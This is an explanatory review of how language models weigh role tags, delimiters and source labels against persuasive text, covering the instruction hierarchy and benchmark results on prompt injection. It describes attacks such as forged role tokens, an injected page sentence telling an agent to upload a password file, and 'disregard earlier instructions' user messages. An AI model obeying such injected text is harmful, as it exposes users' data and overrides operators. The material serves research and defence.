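# Testing whether language models obey control signals or persuasive text

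## Instructions, data and control signals in a model's input

A large language model takes in a sequence of text and generates a continuation. Chatbots, email assistants and agents (programs in which a model carries out a task by calling tools such as a web browser) all work this way. In the model's input, they combine text from the company that built the application, the person using it, and whoever wrote the web pages, emails and files the model reads. These parties deserve different amounts of trust, so the application adds control signals, which are markers that show where a passage came from or how much authority it has. The application or its developer sets these markers, not the author of the passage.

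Persuasive text influences a model through its wording, by imitating a trusted speaker, claiming authority or giving a plausible reason. The marker and the wording conflict when a passage is marked as outside material but reads like an order from the user. If the model follows the order, a stranger who can edit a web page can direct an agent that has access to someone else's mail or files.

### One sequence of tokens

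A chat application stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role and some content. The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, distinguishes five roles (OpenAI, 2025): system for OpenAI's own messages, developer for whoever builds the application, user for the end user, assistant for the model's earlier replies, and tool for the output of programs such as a browser or a code interpreter. The application, not the model, sets each message's role.

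Before the model runs, software joins the messages in this list into a single sequence of tokens, the words and word pieces that the model processes as numbers. Special tokens at the message boundaries mark the type of each message. The model reads the whole sequence and generates a reply. If the reply is a tool call, the application runs the tool, appends the result as a new tool message and runs the model again on the longer sequence. An agent may repeat this loop many times, and text from strangers can come to make up most of what the model reads.

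The special tokens have no power of their own. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, information moves between tokens through attention: each token gets a score against every earlier token, and a higher score means more influence. Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, write the score for tokens i and j as

a_ij = (h_i · h_j) / √d

where h_i and h_j are the tokens' internal vectors and d is the length of those vectors. (Working models first multiply the vectors by learned matrices, which does not affect the point.) No term in the formula stands for the party that supplied either token. A role tag enters the calculation as one more token. The vectors of later tokens can pick up from it the information that they belong to a tool message, and training can teach the model to act on that information, but the formula does not require it.

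Operating systems handle a similar problem more strictly. They run ordinary programs with restricted rights, and the processor blocks forbidden operations whatever the program contains. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) compared language models at the time to a computer that runs every instruction in kernel mode, with full rights.

The architecture does not make a model follow role labels, so the model has to learn this in training. *When Context Gets Root* (2026), a study of harnesses (the software that surrounds a model and assembles its input), traces the effect of role labels to two sources. Providers deliberately train models to prefer instructions from higher roles, and ordinary chat data reinforces this preference because the assistant in it nearly always follows the system prompt. This learned tendency to follow the labels competes with everything else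 the model has learned, including how user requests usually sound.

### Four carriers of control signals

Developers can attach a control signal to text in four ways, which differ in how easily an attacker can counterfeit them.

A **delimiter** is a marker around a span of text that separates data from instructions, such as a pair of quotation marks or an XML tag. The application developer writes it into the prompt. Since it consists of ordinary characters, an attacker who guesses it can type the closing marker inside the data, making the rest of the passage appear to be outside the delimiters. Developers can prevent this by escaping the data, which means rewriting any such characters in it. OpenAI advises developers to put untrusted text in a dedicated block type where one is available, and in JSON, XML or YAML otherwise. Some defences use random markers that an attacker cannot predict.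 Even so, Zhang and colleagues point out that prompt-level defences remain vulnerable to injected text that mimics a legitimate instruction. If that text is persuasive enough, it can work without escaping the delimiters.

A **role tag** consists of the special tokens that mark a span as system, user, assistant, reasoning or tool output. The model's provider defines the tags, and the application decides which text goes under which. A tokenizer can reserve these tokens so that the same characters on a web page are encoded as ordinary text. If the software doesn't do this, an attacker can insert real role tokens. *When Context Gets Root* cites an attack, ChatInject, in which forged role templates made tool output appear more privileged. An attacker can also imitate the style of a role without forging its tags. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) observes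 that attackers control the style of their text even though the provider controls the tags, and reports experiments indicating that models often treat text according to its style rather than its tag.

Role tags have another weakness, even without forgery. A tag records the channel through which text arrived, which may not identify its author. OpenAI gives the example of a user who pastes in an article on productivity and asks for an email summary. The article ends with a request to search the user's mail for social security numbers and forward them. The whole message carries the user tag. OpenAI wants the model to draft the summary and then check whether the user intended the other request.

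A **source label** is text in the prompt that states where another piece of text came from or how far to trust it, for example that the next paragraph is an unverified forum post. The developer or the retrieval software writes it. It is the easiest of the four to imitate because anyone can write a similar sentence. Ye and colleagues count a plain statement that the following text comes from the user as a cue that attackers control. A forged label may differ from a genuine one only in its position in the sequence.

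A **source embedding** marks where each token came from without changing the text. The application passes the model a second sequence that records each token's origin, and the model adds a corresponding vector to the token's internal representation or transforms the representation in some other way. Zhang and colleagues use four origins: the operator's instructions, the assistant's own earlier tokens, the user's direct input, and external content. Text on a web page cannot change the origin recorded for its own tokens, so an attacker would have to compromise the application to forge the signal. However, the attacker can still write persuasive text, and the model still has to learn what each vector implies about trust. The method also requires changes to the model, so a developer who rents access to a closed model cannot use it.

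All four carriers depend on correct labelling. If a harness puts a stranger's text under a privileged tag, good training makes the error worse, because the model has learned to give text under that tag extra weight.

### The instruction hierarchy

Markers identify sources, but a further rule has to decide which source takes priority. The instruction hierarchy of Wallace and colleagues ranks system instructions above user instructions, and user instructions above text in tool outputs. The ranking matters only when instructions conflict. A lower-ranked instruction is "aligned" if it fits the aims of the higher-ranked ones, and the model should follow it. For example, a user may tell a car-sales bot to speak Spanish. An instruction is "misaligned" if it opposes those aims or is unrelated to them. The model should ignore a misaligned instruction if it can continue without following it, and otherwise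 refuse. For their training data on browsing and tool use, Wallace and colleagues made the simplifying assumption that every instruction found there was misaligned.

OpenAI's Model Spec divides authority more finely. Root rules, which come only from the Spec itself, rank highest, followed by system messages from OpenAI, then developers, then users, then guidelines, which are defaults that context alone can displace. (Wallace and colleagues' "system message" came from the application developer, so it corresponds to the developer level here.) Assistant and tool messages have no authority by default, and neither does quoted or untrusted text in any other message. Instructions in such material "MUST be treated as information rather than instructions to follow", unless someone with authority delegates some to it. Under the Spec, lower-level content should also not affect how the model interprets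 higher-level principles, whether it is a command, a moral appeal or a logical argument.

OpenAI published a new edition of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that it updates the chain of command, the Spec's ranking of instructions, and adds a subsection on how conversations, memories and other context should inform the model's view of what people want. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with the previous edition and judged the ranking "fundamentally unchanged", though manipulation by third parties is now one of three named sources of risk. The Spec describes intended behaviour, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) notes that OpenAI concedes its production models "do not yet fully reflect" it.

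These schemes rank the model's own earlier replies differently. Wallace and colleagues place them between the user and tool output, the Model Spec gives them no authority, and Zhang and colleagues place them between the operator and the user. They warrant some caution because OpenAI lets developers submit "assistant" messages that the model never produced. The schemes also differ in their number of levels. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) sets out five and treats violations near the top as more severe, so a tool output that overrides platform safety counts more than a breach lower down.

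### Injection, jailbreaks and conflicts of fact

Prompt injection is text from a less trusted source that gets a model to act as if a more trusted source had given the instruction. Wallace and colleagues call it direct when the end user supplies it and indirect when it arrives in third-party material such as a search result. A jailbreak bypasses the safety behaviour a model learned in training. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether anyone is entitled to make the request. The owner of an inbox may have it forwarded anywhere, so it is injection if a web page triggers the forwarding. A user who extracts instructions for building a weapon has jailbroken the model, because nobody is entitled to them. The categories overlap, and Ye and colleagues class a jailbreak as prompt injection when it works by impersonating a higher role, for instance when a user's message imitates a system prompt.

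The hierarchy ranks instructions but not factual claims. Suppose the system prompt gives a shop's closing time as six, and the shop's website, which arrives as tool output, gives it as eight. The website has no authority to direct the agent, but it may well be the better evidence, and the agent has a browser tool to find such evidence. The model should judge the two claims by their reliability, which a source label can indicate. It fails to do this if it accepts a poorly sourced claim because the claim is well written.

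A claim can have the same effect as a command. OpenAI describes a spam classifier that receives a comment promoting a coin, with a note to language models that the comment is relevant and certainly not spam. The note contains no order, but a model that accepts it as fact still returns the verdict the spammer wanted, which OpenAI lists as a violation.

### A worked example

An agent has a browser and a shell on a machine that holds a file of passwords. The user asks for a summary of a web page. The agent calls the browser, and the application appends the page to the sequence under the tool tag. Most of the page is an ordinary article, but one sentence in the middle asks the agent to upload the password file to an outside address. The sentence is phrased like a user's request, in the first person and the same casual tone. Ye and colleagues ran nearly this experiment and counted an attack as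 successful when the agent uploaded the file.

The tool tag marks everything on the page as outside material with no authority, but one sentence is worded as though the user were speaking. The agent can defer to the tag and treat the sentence as part of the page, or override the tag and act on the sentence as though the user had typed it.

| What the agent does | How to classify it |
|---|---|
| Summarises the article and leaves the file alone | Deference |
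| Summarises the article and mentions that it contains an upload request | Deference |
| Asks the user whether they want the upload | Deference, since the decision returns to the user |
| Refuses to summarise the page | No override, but the task has failed |
| Attempts the upload, and the network blocks it | Override, although the attacker gains nothing |
| Uploads the file | Override, and a successful attack |

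For cases like this one, Wallace and colleagues trained towards a stricter standard they called context ignorance, under which the model should answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. A summary that mentions the upload request fails this standard, although many users would be glad of the warning.

A model may resist an injected command for reasons other than the tag. Ye and colleagues distinguish between recognising the page as tool output, and so disregarding any command in it, and recognising a request for secrets as a familiar attack. Replacing the upload request with a harmless one, such as a request to write the summary in French, helps to tell these apart. An agent that leaves the passwords alone but switches to French has probably judged each request by how it looks, with little regard for its source.

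### When the user wants the document's instructions followed

If the user has asked an agent to do what a document says, the agent should follow the document's instructions even though they arrive under a tool tag. If the user in the example had written "set up my printer by following the steps on this page", the page would have the same tag, but an agent that ignored every instruction in it would be useless. OpenAI allows for this kind of delegation, even when it is implicit. For example, a coding assistant should normally follow a project's README and AGENTS files, because they exist to instruct whoever works on the code.

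Authority delegated to text in a model's input has limits that tags don't record. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer gives a shop assistant a customer's preferences in quotation marks and permits it to use them for style only. The preferences include a closing phrase and a demand for any shipping discount the customer requests. The assistant should use the phrase and refuse free shipping, and OpenAI counts a failure to do either as a violation. In another example, a user tells an agent to carry out the security updates on a company wiki page, which an attacker has altered to include directions to turn off two-factor authentication. Although the user delegated authority to the page, OpenAI expects the agent to stop and ask, because the directions could do serious harm and don't look like anything an IT department would issue.

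For the cases in between, OpenAI advises models to ignore instructions that are plainly unrelated to the task, follow those that are clearly intended and low in risk, and ask about those that might be intended but could have serious side effects. An AGENTS file in the working directory deserves more trust than a stray text file in a downloads folder, and a random web page deserves none. The model has to judge what the user meant, which it cannot do from the tool tag alone. Wallace and colleagues noted that a model that never followed instructions in lower-ranked text would be safe from prompt injection but much worse at following instructions.

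## Separating role, position and label in conflict tests

A simple test of role tags puts one instruction in the system prompt and a conflicting one in a tool result, then counts how often the model follows each. The count doesn't show why the model followed one over the other, because the two texts differ in position and wording as well as in tag. The system prompt normally comes first and reads like a policy, while the tool result comes later and reads like data. A model that follows the tool result may have disregarded the tag, favoured whatever came last, or been swayed by the wording. The cause matters to developers because moving a policy to another place in the prompt can fix a problem of position but not one of wording.

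Most benchmarks of the instruction hierarchy treat each source as one unit, so they can't separate the effects of role, position and label. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) separated these effects in *Position, Role or Label?* by keeping each instruction's text fixed and changing only how it reached the model.

### The WhoWins benchmark

The WhoWins benchmark has 1,080 scenarios. Each consists of a task and up to five instructions that no reply can satisfy all at once. In one scenario, the task is to write the response body for a web service, and each instruction demands a different way of capitalising the field names. In others, the instructions conflict over which tool the model calls first, where it writes a file, in what order it performs three steps, or whether it carries out a restricted action. Claude Opus 5 agents wrote the scenarios one at a time, and the researchers reviewed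 every batch. The writing guide ruled out any option that was obviously the most sensible, since a model might choose it regardless of who asked.

The instructions come from five sources. An operator's policy and a repository's configuration file are both in the system message, each under a source label. The user writes an ordinary message. A tool call that reads a configuration returns the tool result, and a memory note from an earlier session appears as a labelled user message. For gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model family, the operator's text goes in the developer message because that chat format reserves the system message for its own settings.

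| Experiment | What changes between trials |
|---|---|
| Ladder | Which two, three or five sources conflict, and in what order |
| Operator | Whether the operator's line is in the real system message or is the same labelled text in a user message, and whether it comes first or last |
| Boundary | Whether a user's line and a memory note share a message, and which comes first |
| Context | Whether the instructions stand alone or inside realistic text |
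| Agreement | How many sources ask for the same thing |
| Load | How many instructions there are, and how many of them conflict |
| Tiers | Which of two instructions carries the higher declared priority |

Laddha and colleagues ran these experiments on 14 open-weight models. Five belong to the Qwen 3 family (0.6 to 14 billion parameters), seven to Qwen 3.5 (0.8 to 122 billion) and two to gpt-oss (20 and 120 billion). The Qwen models ran with and without "thinking", a stretch of reasoning before the answer, while gpt-oss always reasons. The resulting 26 configurations produced 1,887,356 replies, all scored by code. The main percentages are shares of decided replies, meaning those that carried out exactly one source's instruction.

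### Order and message boundaries

When the user's line and the memory note shared one message, the model followed the first line 72 to 95% of the time, depending on the configuration. When the same two lines were in separate messages, with the same role tag, that share fell by 20 to 61 percentage points, and the model followed the later message more often in 16 of the 26 configurations. A benchmark that puts both instructions in one message can therefore show a preference for the first, while one that separates them can show the opposite preference in the same model.

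| Result, by model family | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First line wins, both in one message | 72–90% | 80–95% | 75–76% |
| First line wins, separate messages | 25–48% | 23–63% | 53% |
| Later line wins among user, tool and memory lines | 69–89% | 60–81% | 51–58% |
| Operator's line, sent first, beats a later line | 6–17% | 12–42% | 63–76% |

Qwen 3 mostly follows the later message, and it follows an operator's line less often than the early position alone would predict. With thinking turned off, Qwen3-14B followed the later of two user, tool or memory lines 89% of the time and the earlier one 11%. It followed an operator's line in the early position only 6% of the time. Order among those three sources barely affects the gpt-oss models, which usually follow the operator. This fits with OpenAI having trained them to prioritise developer messages over user messages. However,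 gpt-oss also uses a different chat format from Qwen, and two models are a small sample to generalise from.

The later line's advantage also depends on where the task appears. On Qwen 3, it shrank by 17 to 29 points when both lines came before the task. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a model may read a line after the task as a correction to it. Indirect prompt injections often come after the task too, in a tool result that follows the user's request.

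Results for two conflicting sources do not determine what happens when three conflict. Suppose a model makes a new ranking of instructions A, B and C on each trial and follows the highest-ranked one present. One model might rank them ABC in 50% of trials, BAC in 20% and CBA in 30%. Another might rank them ABC in 20%, BAC in 50% and CAB in 30%. For both models, A beats B half the time, and A and B each beat C 70% of the time. Pairwise tests therefore cannot distinguish the models, however many are run, but when all three instructions are present, the first model follows A in 50% of trials and the second in 20%.

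Laddha and colleagues tested larger conflicts directly. Forecasts based on pairwise conflicts became more accurate in all 26 configurations once they accounted for where the task appeared. In the Agreement experiment, an instruction repeated by several sources won about as often as the sources' separate strengths predicted, and its win rate never exceeded the forecast by more than 7 points. The number of instructions in the prompt had no consistent effect across the model families.

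### A system message against the same words in a user message

The Operator experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of the role tag. It puts the operator's line, including its source label, either in the real system message or in a user message at the same position relative to the competing line. If the system tag carries authority, the model should follow the operator's line more often when it is in the real system message.

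It won less often in tool-call and file-writing tasks. When the operator's line came first, the real system message (the developer message on gpt-oss) did worse relative to the labelled copy in all 26 configurations, by 6 to 49 points.

Laddha and colleagues point out that chat templates, the code that turns a list of messages into tokens, write the definitions of the available tools into the system or developer turn. A policy in the real system message therefore sits beside those definitions, while the labelled copy comes after them. In format tasks, which offer no task tools, no configuration showed a reliable drop, so the tool definitions, rather than the system tag, may be weakening the policy. But they cannot explain the whole pattern, because the step-ordering and refusal tasks also offer tools, and there the developer message raised the operator's wins on gpt-oss by 19 to 26 points.

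The tag's effect also depends on position. When the operator's line came last, the two gpt-oss models followed it about 88% of the time if it was in a real developer message and 54 to 63% of the time if it was labelled user text. On Qwen 3, moving a real system message from first to last raised its win rate by 20 to 48 points, but it won a majority of conflicts in only three of ten configurations. Qwen 3.5's template rejects a system message that is not first, so developers using it cannot put the system message last.

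Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, also separated role from position, but used factual advice instead of commands. The test gave Qwen3.5-27B, with thinking off, 300 four-option questions that it had answered correctly in every screening trial. A note recommended a wrong answer from one of three places: the end of the system message, the top of the user message, or after the answer options. The first two places are next to each other but have different roles. The error rate was lower when the note was in the system message than when it was at the top of the user message, by 3.4 points for a bare claim and 5.6 points for a claim with a false argument attached.

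Position mattered more, and its effect depended on what the note contained. A bare claim produced errors on 10.9% of questions when it was in the system message and 21.7% when it came after the options. With the false argument attached, the error rate was 67.2% when the note was at the top of the user message and 40.4% when it came after the options. A test that tries persuasive text in only one position could therefore badly underestimate its effect. Ni's questions involved no tools, so the small role effect is consistent with WhoWins, where Qwen3.5-27B showed no reliable difference between the real system message and the labelled copy in format tasks.

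Closed models have had less of this testing. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, moved a block of up to 160 writing rules between the system prompt and the user turn, always keeping it before the task. With 160 rules, placing the block in the user turn raised compliance by 6.6 points on Claude Haiku 4.5 and lowered it by 8.7 on Gemini 3.5 Flash, with no reliable difference on Claude Sonnet 5. The prompts contained no conflicting instructions, so the differences reflect how well the models follow rules from each place, not which source they obey. Without a no-conflict baseline, a researcher running a conflict test would wrongly attribute these differences to the instruction hierarchy.

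### Same-channel controls and System Authority Delta

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, estimated the effect of the system role by subtraction. They wrote 41 pairs of mutually exclusive constraints on the form of a reply, such as JSON against plain English or past tense against present, and combined them with 50 tasks. Each model faced four conditions:

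- A: one constraint in the system prompt and only the task in the user message.
- B: one constraint in the user message and no system prompt.
- C: one constraint in the system prompt and its opposite in the user message.
- D: both constraints in a single user message, which is the same-channel control.

Every pair ran in both directions, so each constraint appeared in the system prompt in one of them. Condition C also crossed five framings of the system instruction with five framings of the user's, which gives 41 × 2 × 50 × 25 = 102,500 conflict prompts. The other conditions add 4,100 each, bringing the total to 114,800 prompts per model.

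Conditions A and B confirm that the constraints are easy. All eight models followed them at least 94% of the time when nothing opposed them. Under conflict, the share of replies that followed the system constraint and not the user's ranged from 0.10 to 0.96. To find how much of this came from the system role, Balp-Straffon and colleagues defined

System Authority Delta = S − D

where S is system compliance under conflict with no extra framing, and D is the rate at which the first of the two instructions wins in the same-channel control. Suppose two models both follow the system prompt in 60% of conflicts. If one follows the first instruction 40% of the time when both are in a user message, its delta is +0.20, and the system role seems to help. If the other does so 85% of the time, its delta is −0.25.

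The eight models fell into three groups by delta. Gemma-4-31B (+0.45), gpt-oss-20b (+0.20) and Gemma-4-E4B (+0.19) respected the hierarchy. Gemma-3-27B (+0.02) and Gemma-4-E2B (−0.03) showed no effect. Llama-3.1-8B (−0.29), Llama-3.3-70B (−0.26) and Qwen2.5-7B (−0.15) were "anti-hierarchy", following the system prompt less often than their same-channel rate would predict. Gemma-3-27B is a useful check on the method because its chat template has no system role and pastes system text into the user's turn. Its delta was close to zero, as expected.

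The negative values are harder to interpret because the subtraction changes two things. Condition C differs from condition D in its role tags, but it also splits the instructions into two messages. Let U be the rate at which the first instruction wins when both arrive in separate *user* messages. Then

S − D = (S − U) + (U − D)

where S − U is the effect of the system tag and U − D is the effect of splitting the message. Balp-Straffon and colleagues did not measure U. In WhoWins, the split alone cost the first line at least 20 points on every model. If it cost a model 35 points and the system tag won back 20, the delta would be −0.15, the same as Qwen2.5-7B's, even though the tag had helped. WhoWins includes no Llama or Qwen2.5 models, so this remains a possibility and not a correction. Positive deltas are safer evidence of a role effect, since a penalty for splitting would make them smaller.

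The framings show how persuasive text interacts with the role tag. A user message that told the model to disregard earlier instructions cut system compliance to 0.02 or less on both Llama models, but caused no comparable collapse in the three models that respected the hierarchy. A system prompt that claimed absolute priority raised compliance by 0.27 on gpt-oss-20b and hardly changed it on Llama-3.1-8B. On the Llama models, then, claims of authority worked when they came from the user and failed when they came from the system. (Balp-Straffon and colleagues also probed and steered the models' internal activations.)

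### Choosing the denominator

In many conflict trials the model follows neither instruction. It may ask a question, do something nobody requested, or produce output the scoring code cannot classify. Laddha and colleagues call a reply usable if it was complete and free of recorded faults, and decided if it also carried out exactly one source's instruction. The share of usable replies that follow the control signal is p × d, where p is the share of decided replies that follow the control signal and d is the share of usable replies that are decided.

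In the Tiers experiment, each of two conflicting instructions carries a priority number from 1 to 6, and the system message states that the lower number wins. Qwen3.5-27B with thinking followed this rule in 98.51% of decided replies but only 87.08% of usable ones. Dividing 87.08 by 98.51 gives d = 88.4%. The last three columns of the table below give the results as counts per 1,000 usable replies.

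| Model, with thinking | Rule followed, decided | Rule followed, usable | Follows rule | Overrides it | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.51% | 87.08% | 871 | 13 | 116 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 91.54% | 47.89% | 479 | 44 | 477 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 69.73% | 56.02% | 560 | 243 | 197 |

Whether gpt-oss-20b ranks above Qwen3.5-2B depends on the denominator. It follows the rule far more often among decided replies but less often among usable replies, partly because it often takes no action and usually asks for missing content instead. A security team may accept that, since the model rarely acts on the wrong instruction, but a company that needs the task done will care more that it completes fewer than half of its tasks as the rule requires. The operator results change similarly. When an operator's line came first, gpt-oss-20b followed it in 63% of decided replies but 35% of usable ones,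 slightly below the usable-reply rate for Qwen3.5-27B without thinking.

Counting unusable replies as failures can reverse an effect. In tests by Laddha and colleagues, thinking raised Qwen3-14B's compliance with the priority rule by 7 points among decided replies but lowered it by 5 points across all replies, with unusable ones counted as failures.

Ni handles unfinished replies by calculating each comparison twice, once with every missing result counted against the effect and once with every one counted for it. If the two results have different signs, Ni draws no conclusion about direction. The same approach gives Qwen3.5-27B an override rate in the Tiers experiment of between 1.3% of usable replies, if none of the 116 "neither" replies was an override, and 12.9%, if all of them were. The upper figure is surely too high, but the gap matters because most of this model's undecided replies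 in the Ladder experiment were outputs that the scoring code could not classify, and some of those may have followed one of the instructions in a form the code missed.

### Designing a fair conflict test

A fair test keeps an instruction's wording fixed when it changes the role or position, because even irrelevant text can alter the result. When Ni added unrelated everyday sentences to a bare wrong claim, the error rate fell by 4 to 7 points. Each instruction should also appear in each role, because models follow some instructions more readily than others. On Llama-3.1-8B, a simple classifier used only the constraint, the framings and the direction to predict which instruction the model would follow, with 80% balanced accuracy (the average accuracy over the two outcomes).

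The test should present each conflicting pair in both orders, both within one message and split across two. Sending the same labelled text under different role tags separates the tag's effect from that of the words. Changing only the source label, as Liao did in an audit of agents' actions, isolates the label's effect.

Single-instruction baselines show what a model does when there is no conflict. In WhoWins, models favored the user's instruction over one in a tool result in every configuration. They also carried out a lone instruction up to 25 points more often when it came from the user than when a tool returned it, so some of the user's apparent authority did not depend on a conflict.

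Scoring by code gives identical replies identical scores, but the code needs testing too. Balp-Straffon and colleagues revised 19 of their 41 verifiers after auditing them. One remaining verifier treats the absence of past-tense verbs as present tense, so it gave credit to a future-tense reply. The options must also be mutually exclusive. Valid JSON can also be valid YAML, so a careless test could record one reply as obeying both instructions. Laddha and colleagues tested their format classifiers on 1,382 written replies, including near misses designed to cause errors.

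A report of the results should list overrides, deference and non-answers separately, so that readers can calculate whichever rate they need. It should also have a separate column for whether the reply mentions the conflict. Gemma-3-27B commented on the conflict in 34% of its replies to Balp-Straffon and colleagues' conflict prompts, yet the system role had almost no effect on which side it took. In WhoWins, at most 2.92% of decided replies to two-way conflicts mentioned the conflict or hedged, so a user would rarely learn that the model had dropped an instruction.

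### Short instructions and open models

Most WhoWins instructions are a single synthetic line in English, and each source has only one label wording. Laddha and colleagues tested the effect of using single lines by placing the same instructions inside realistic documents, such as an operator prompt of about 200 words, in 50 tool and file-writing scenarios. The operator's line, sent first, then won 15 to 30 percentage points less often on gpt-oss. Its win rate fell from 47% to 15% on Qwen3.5-122B without thinking, but rose in five of the ten Qwen 3 configurations. Because the competing instructions also gained surrounding text, the experiment does not show which change was responsible. Still, these shifts show that percentages from one-line conflicts are poor estimates of what an agent will do with a real system prompt.

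The conflicts are also mild. WhoWins sets plain instructions against each other without arguments or attacks, and Balp-Straffon and colleagues test matters of format and style, where little is at stake. A model might protect a password more reliably than it follows an instruction about verb tense, or it might more readily follow an attacker's instructions if the attacker has had time to refine the wording.

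Both studies use only open-weight models, and the three models in the anti-hierarchy group date from 2024. Providers of hosted models can add system prompts and input processing that an outside tester cannot see. Even if the tester sends the same messages in each condition, the text that reaches the model may differ.

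## Override rates on instruction-hierarchy benchmarks

Most published benchmarks of the instruction hierarchy use plain conflicts. Two sources ask for incompatible things, and nobody has refined the lower-ranked text against the model under test. Even so, one model's results can differ enormously between benchmarks. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-Benchmark*, found that GPT-5.4 kept to the higher-ranked instruction in 97.5% of conflicts and Claude Opus 4.6 in 98.2%. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, found that the same two models passed only about 40% of tasks. (Both models date from early 2026, and their developers have since released newer ones.)

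These figures are pass rates. A reply can also fail by following neither instruction, so 100% minus the pass rate is only an upper limit on the override rate.

### IHEval

*IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) contains 3,538 examples across nine tasks and uses code to score every reply. Two tasks set formatting rules, over one turn or several. Three are standard language tasks, including one where the system message asks for the verbs in a text but the user asks for a Spanish translation. Two more cast the model as a security system that grants access only for the right password. In the last two, a tool result contains a conflicting instruction, which either belongs to the retrieved content or comes from an attacker.

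Each task has three versions. The reference version puts everything in a single user message. The aligned version splits the same material between roles without creating a conflict. The conflict version adds a lower-ranked instruction that opposes the main one. The drop in performance from the reference version to the conflict version shows how much worse the model does on tasks it could otherwise do.

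| Model | Reference | Aligned | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.9 | 91.0 | 70.0 |
| Qwen-2 72B | 87.6 | 85.7 | 47.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.6 | 84.2 | 44.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 85.9 | 85.1 | 30.7 |
| Mistral Large | 87.5 | 86.3 | 29.4 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 92.3 | 78.8 | 14.0 |

All six models date from 2024, so these figures are out of date. They show that ordinary competence had little to do with respecting the hierarchy at the time. Llama-3.1 70B had the best reference score in the table and the worst conflict score. GPT-4o's lead probably reflects OpenAI's training on the hierarchy, which Wallace and colleagues described in 2024.

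The scores average several measures, including accuracy and F1 (which compares the model's list of verbs with the correct one), so a score of 70 does not mean the model obeyed the wrong source in 30% of trials. Some of the loss occurs even without conflict. On the task where the retrieved content contains its own instructions, Llama-3.1 70B fell from 89.0 in the reference version to 20.3 in the aligned one, and then to 2.2 when the instructions conflicted. IHEval also lowers a model's score for asking for clarification, although that is a form of deference.

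### Job titles and role tags

*Control Illusion* (Geng et al., 2026) tested six models on simple formatting conflicts between a system message and a user message. The models did not reliably follow the system message, and they tended to follow some kinds of constraint whichever role carried them. Social framings, such as attributing one instruction to a chief executive and the other to an intern, had more effect on which instruction the models followed than the system and user roles did.

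Geng and colleagues suggest that models learn social rank from ordinary pretraining text, before they are trained on role tags. If so, the cue with the stronger effect was one an attacker can type. The six models belong to the same generation as IHEval's, so this result is also historical. It fits with how the two Llama models responded to claims of authority in the tests by Balp-Straffon and colleagues.

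### User messages and tool outputs in IH-Benchmark

*Control Illusion* covers only conflicts between system and user instructions. McCauley and colleagues at the security company HiddenLayer added conflicts between the user and tool outputs. Their benchmark has 2,336 scenarios. In 459 of them, a user's request conflicts with a system constraint, and in 1,536, an instruction in a tool output conflicts with the user's task. The other 341 contain no conflict and test whether models refuse ordinary requests.

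The scenarios come from 44 families of constraint, such as banning a word, restricting a tool's arguments or preserving the facts in a tool's response. In the general tool scenarios, the conversation already includes the tool's result, so every model receives the same text. In the others, simulated agents call the tools themselves. The conflicting instruction appears in a repository's README for a coding agent, in a product description for a shopping assistant, and in a support ticket for a health-support agent.

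A model passes a tool conflict if it doesn't follow the injected instruction, even if it stops work and warns the user. Code grades most cases, and a second language model grades 189 scenarios that code can't grade reliably, such as those that depend on whether a reply discusses a forbidden topic. McCauley and colleagues ran each of 37 models once. The table shows the percentage of conflicts passed by each of the 13 models they chose to represent the range.

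| Model | System v. user | User v. tool | Tool: coding | Tool: retail | Tool: health | Tool: general | All conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.4 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 98.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.6 | 97.5 | 100.0 | 99.0 | 100.0 | 97.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.3 | 86.6 | 97.9 | 96.9 | 95.8 | 84.2 | 87.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.2 | 84.2 | 83.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 81.8 | 85.6 |
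| GLM 5 | 92.2 | 82.4 | 87.5 | 96.9 | 100.0 | 79.5 | 84.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.7 | 79.0 | 72.9 | 89.6 | 99.0 | 77.2 | 82.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B, reasoning | 96.1 | 78.2 | 56.2 | 92.7 | 97.9 | 77.3 | 82.3 |
| Grok 4.20, reasoning | 96.9 | 65.6 | 27.1 | 67.7 | 50.0 | 69.6 | 72.8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 52.9 | 64.2 | 8.3 | 75.0 | 22.9 | 70.8 | 61.6 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 73.9 | 55.3 | 74.0 | 94.8 | 88.5 | 48.3 | 59.6 |
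| DeepSeek V3.1 | 67.3 | 34.6 | 45.8 | 54.2 | 95.8 | 27.6 | 42.2 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 79.1 | 29.6 | 39.6 | 67.7 | 88.5 | 21.4 | 41.0 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 64.5 | 7.4 | 1.0 | 6.2 | 22.9 | 6.7 | 20.5 |
| Average of all 37 | 85.4 | 68.6 | 69.2 | 84.9 | 89.0 | 65.8 | 72.5 |

A model can uphold the system prompt against users and still follow instructions planted in text it reads through tools. Grok 4.20 with reasoning upheld the system prompt in 96.9% of conflicts with the user but resisted only 27.1% of the instructions planted in the coding agent's README. Tests with hostile users alone would have missed this weakness. The setting matters much less in system-user conflicts, where the average across 37 models ranges from 83.8% in general scenarios to 87.5% in retail.

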